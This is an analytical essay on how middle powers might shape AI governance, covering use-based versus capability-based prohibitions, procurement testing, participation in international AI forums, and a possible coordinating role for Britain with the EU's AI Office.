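Anton Leicht, who wants middle powers to bargain for access, thinks they have misjudged what regulation can achieve. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would find it politically hard to enforce against frontier companies. He also argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that sees control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Foreign rules for technology companies once worked partly because they attracted little political attention, but AI rules now attract more. Leicht concludes that middle powers should regulate how people and organisations use AI.

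Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments already do. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban an ability. Governments find uses easier to regulate because they already have power over the users. A financial regulator, for example, can tell its banks how to use a chatbot without waiting for a new law.

Leicht's advice works well for a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's loan decisions, where the harm depends on how someone uses the system, but much less well for dangerous abilities that a model acquires in training. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safeguards, and a country that regulates only users has to catch each offender afterwards. The problem is worse for weapons. The study found only one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,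 and none on offensive hacking abilities.

Governments can use their purchasing to encourage testing. Japan requires companies that supply generative AI to public bodies to complete check sheets on testing, with new checks after a major update. If several large economies asked for the same evidence before buying, a developer would have a commercial reason to produce it, wherever it was based. A company could still sell an unsafe model to other buyers.

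### A seat, a vote and a veto

Supporters of inclusion also argue that people everywhere live with the effects of AI and should have a say in its rules. But "having a say" can mean very different things. A government with a seat can speak, one with a vote can help to decide, and one with a veto can stop a decision. Most recent AI meetings have offered seats:

| Process | Who takes part | What it gives them |
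|---|---|---|
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Governments, companies and others | A seat, and for governments a choice whether to endorse a voluntary declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | All 193 UN member states, companies and civil society | A seat |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | A say over the shared evidence, but no policy recommendations |
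| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed | 29 countries had signed by August 2026 | A place among the founders, but no clear commitments so far |

More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The declaration was easier to endorse because it imposed no binding duties.

The UN dialogue in Geneva was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the later private dialogue saw the UN forum as the first real chance for governments in poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The UN has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel has a three-year term, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would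 politicise its evidence. Without recommendations, the panel is probably more trustworthy but also easier to ignore.

China presents its organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI. The signatories include no Western countries and few African ones, and participants in the private dialogue thought it was mostly for show. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models. A founding member could still gain influence if the organisation later adopts fair voting rules and a serious budget.

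When a country joins a rule-making process can affect how much influence it has over the rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, produced the only binding international treaty on AI. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income countries. None was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final, so they could comment on how others applied the treaty but could not change its text.

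Wider participation also changes which problems get attention. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has few chips may reasonably care more about access than about superintelligence. The difference also shows that inviting more governments does not necessarily bring in more of the public's views.

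There is little evidence yet that governments comply better with AI rules they helped to write, because so few international rules exist. Even a vote on those rules would have little effect if they didn't apply to developers. None of the four processes lets a participant veto what OpenAI or DeepSeek trains next.

### What wider participation costs

Agreement usually takes longer with more participants. Even close allies can disagree. Brookings reports that France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and that the EU joined only in late June 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects middle powers generally to form changing groups around particular projects, because their interests and values differ too much for a united front.

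A larger group can also produce weaker texts, since any government whose agreement the others need can demand softer wording. Poorer countries aren't always the ones asking for this. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in Schwab and colleagues' sample, which would require model testing and risk assessments. None has become law. Several countries with larger AI industries, such as Japan and Singapore, prefer voluntary approaches.

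The most serious objection is that some governments want AI for repression. Carnegie Endowment warns against idealising middle powers, since not all of them are admirable or ready to cooperate. A government that tracks protesters with face recognition has an obvious reason to keep surveillance out of a treaty. The EU's AI Act has eight prohibitions, covering practices such as scraping facial images and using biometric data to infer political opinions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international bans, lists mass surveillance among its examples of possible bans, but human rights and justice isn't among the six areas where it reports convergence in its workshops. That omission is only weak evidence that agreement on human rights and justice is harder, since the choice of workshop topics may explain it.

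Excluding repressive governments altogether would create a different danger, because a pathogen designed with AI can spread from any country. Governments could make one narrow agreement against helping people make biological weapons, which needs China and as many other countries as possible. A smaller group of democracies could then set stricter rules on surveillance in a separate agreement, so that governments that practise it don't write the rules.

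Even the narrow agreement may not happen until there is a disaster. Chatham House (March 2026) concluded that the current political economy of AI makes global coordination close to impossible. The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in capacity. Chatham House advised states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to coordinate afterwards. Joint tests and shared reporting systems would be useful preparation because governments could build on them quickly once a crisis had frightened leaders into acting.

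### What Britain could coordinate

In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do it. An earlier Chatham House article, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), drew on past cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger against hacking when they work together. In December, the think tank's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) added that the UK could use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but would need the support of the United States and China.

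Britain is well placed to organise joint testing because it has the most experienced institute among the middle powers. It is less well placed to lead on binding rules, because none of its 12 binding provisions applies to a model's developer and its institute still relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models sold in Britain, without waiting for an international agreement. The United States might object, and a company could withhold its newest model from British customers, so the right would be stronger if several countries adopted it together.

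Britain could also connect other countries' testers to the EU's AI Office, the only middle-power body that can act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries record serious incidents in the categories the EU's code of practice already uses, then share the records with the office. The office can demand information from developers, test models itself, and require developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

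For example, a Kenyan team might discover that a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent when someone asks in Kiswahili. Kenya could not force an American developer to fix the problem. If Europeans used the same model, the EU's AI Office could investigate, and a change to the model itself would probably protect Kenyans too. But Kenya would still depend on European officials to take up the case, and the office already has too few staff for its work. Other countries might have to lend it testers as well as send it reports.
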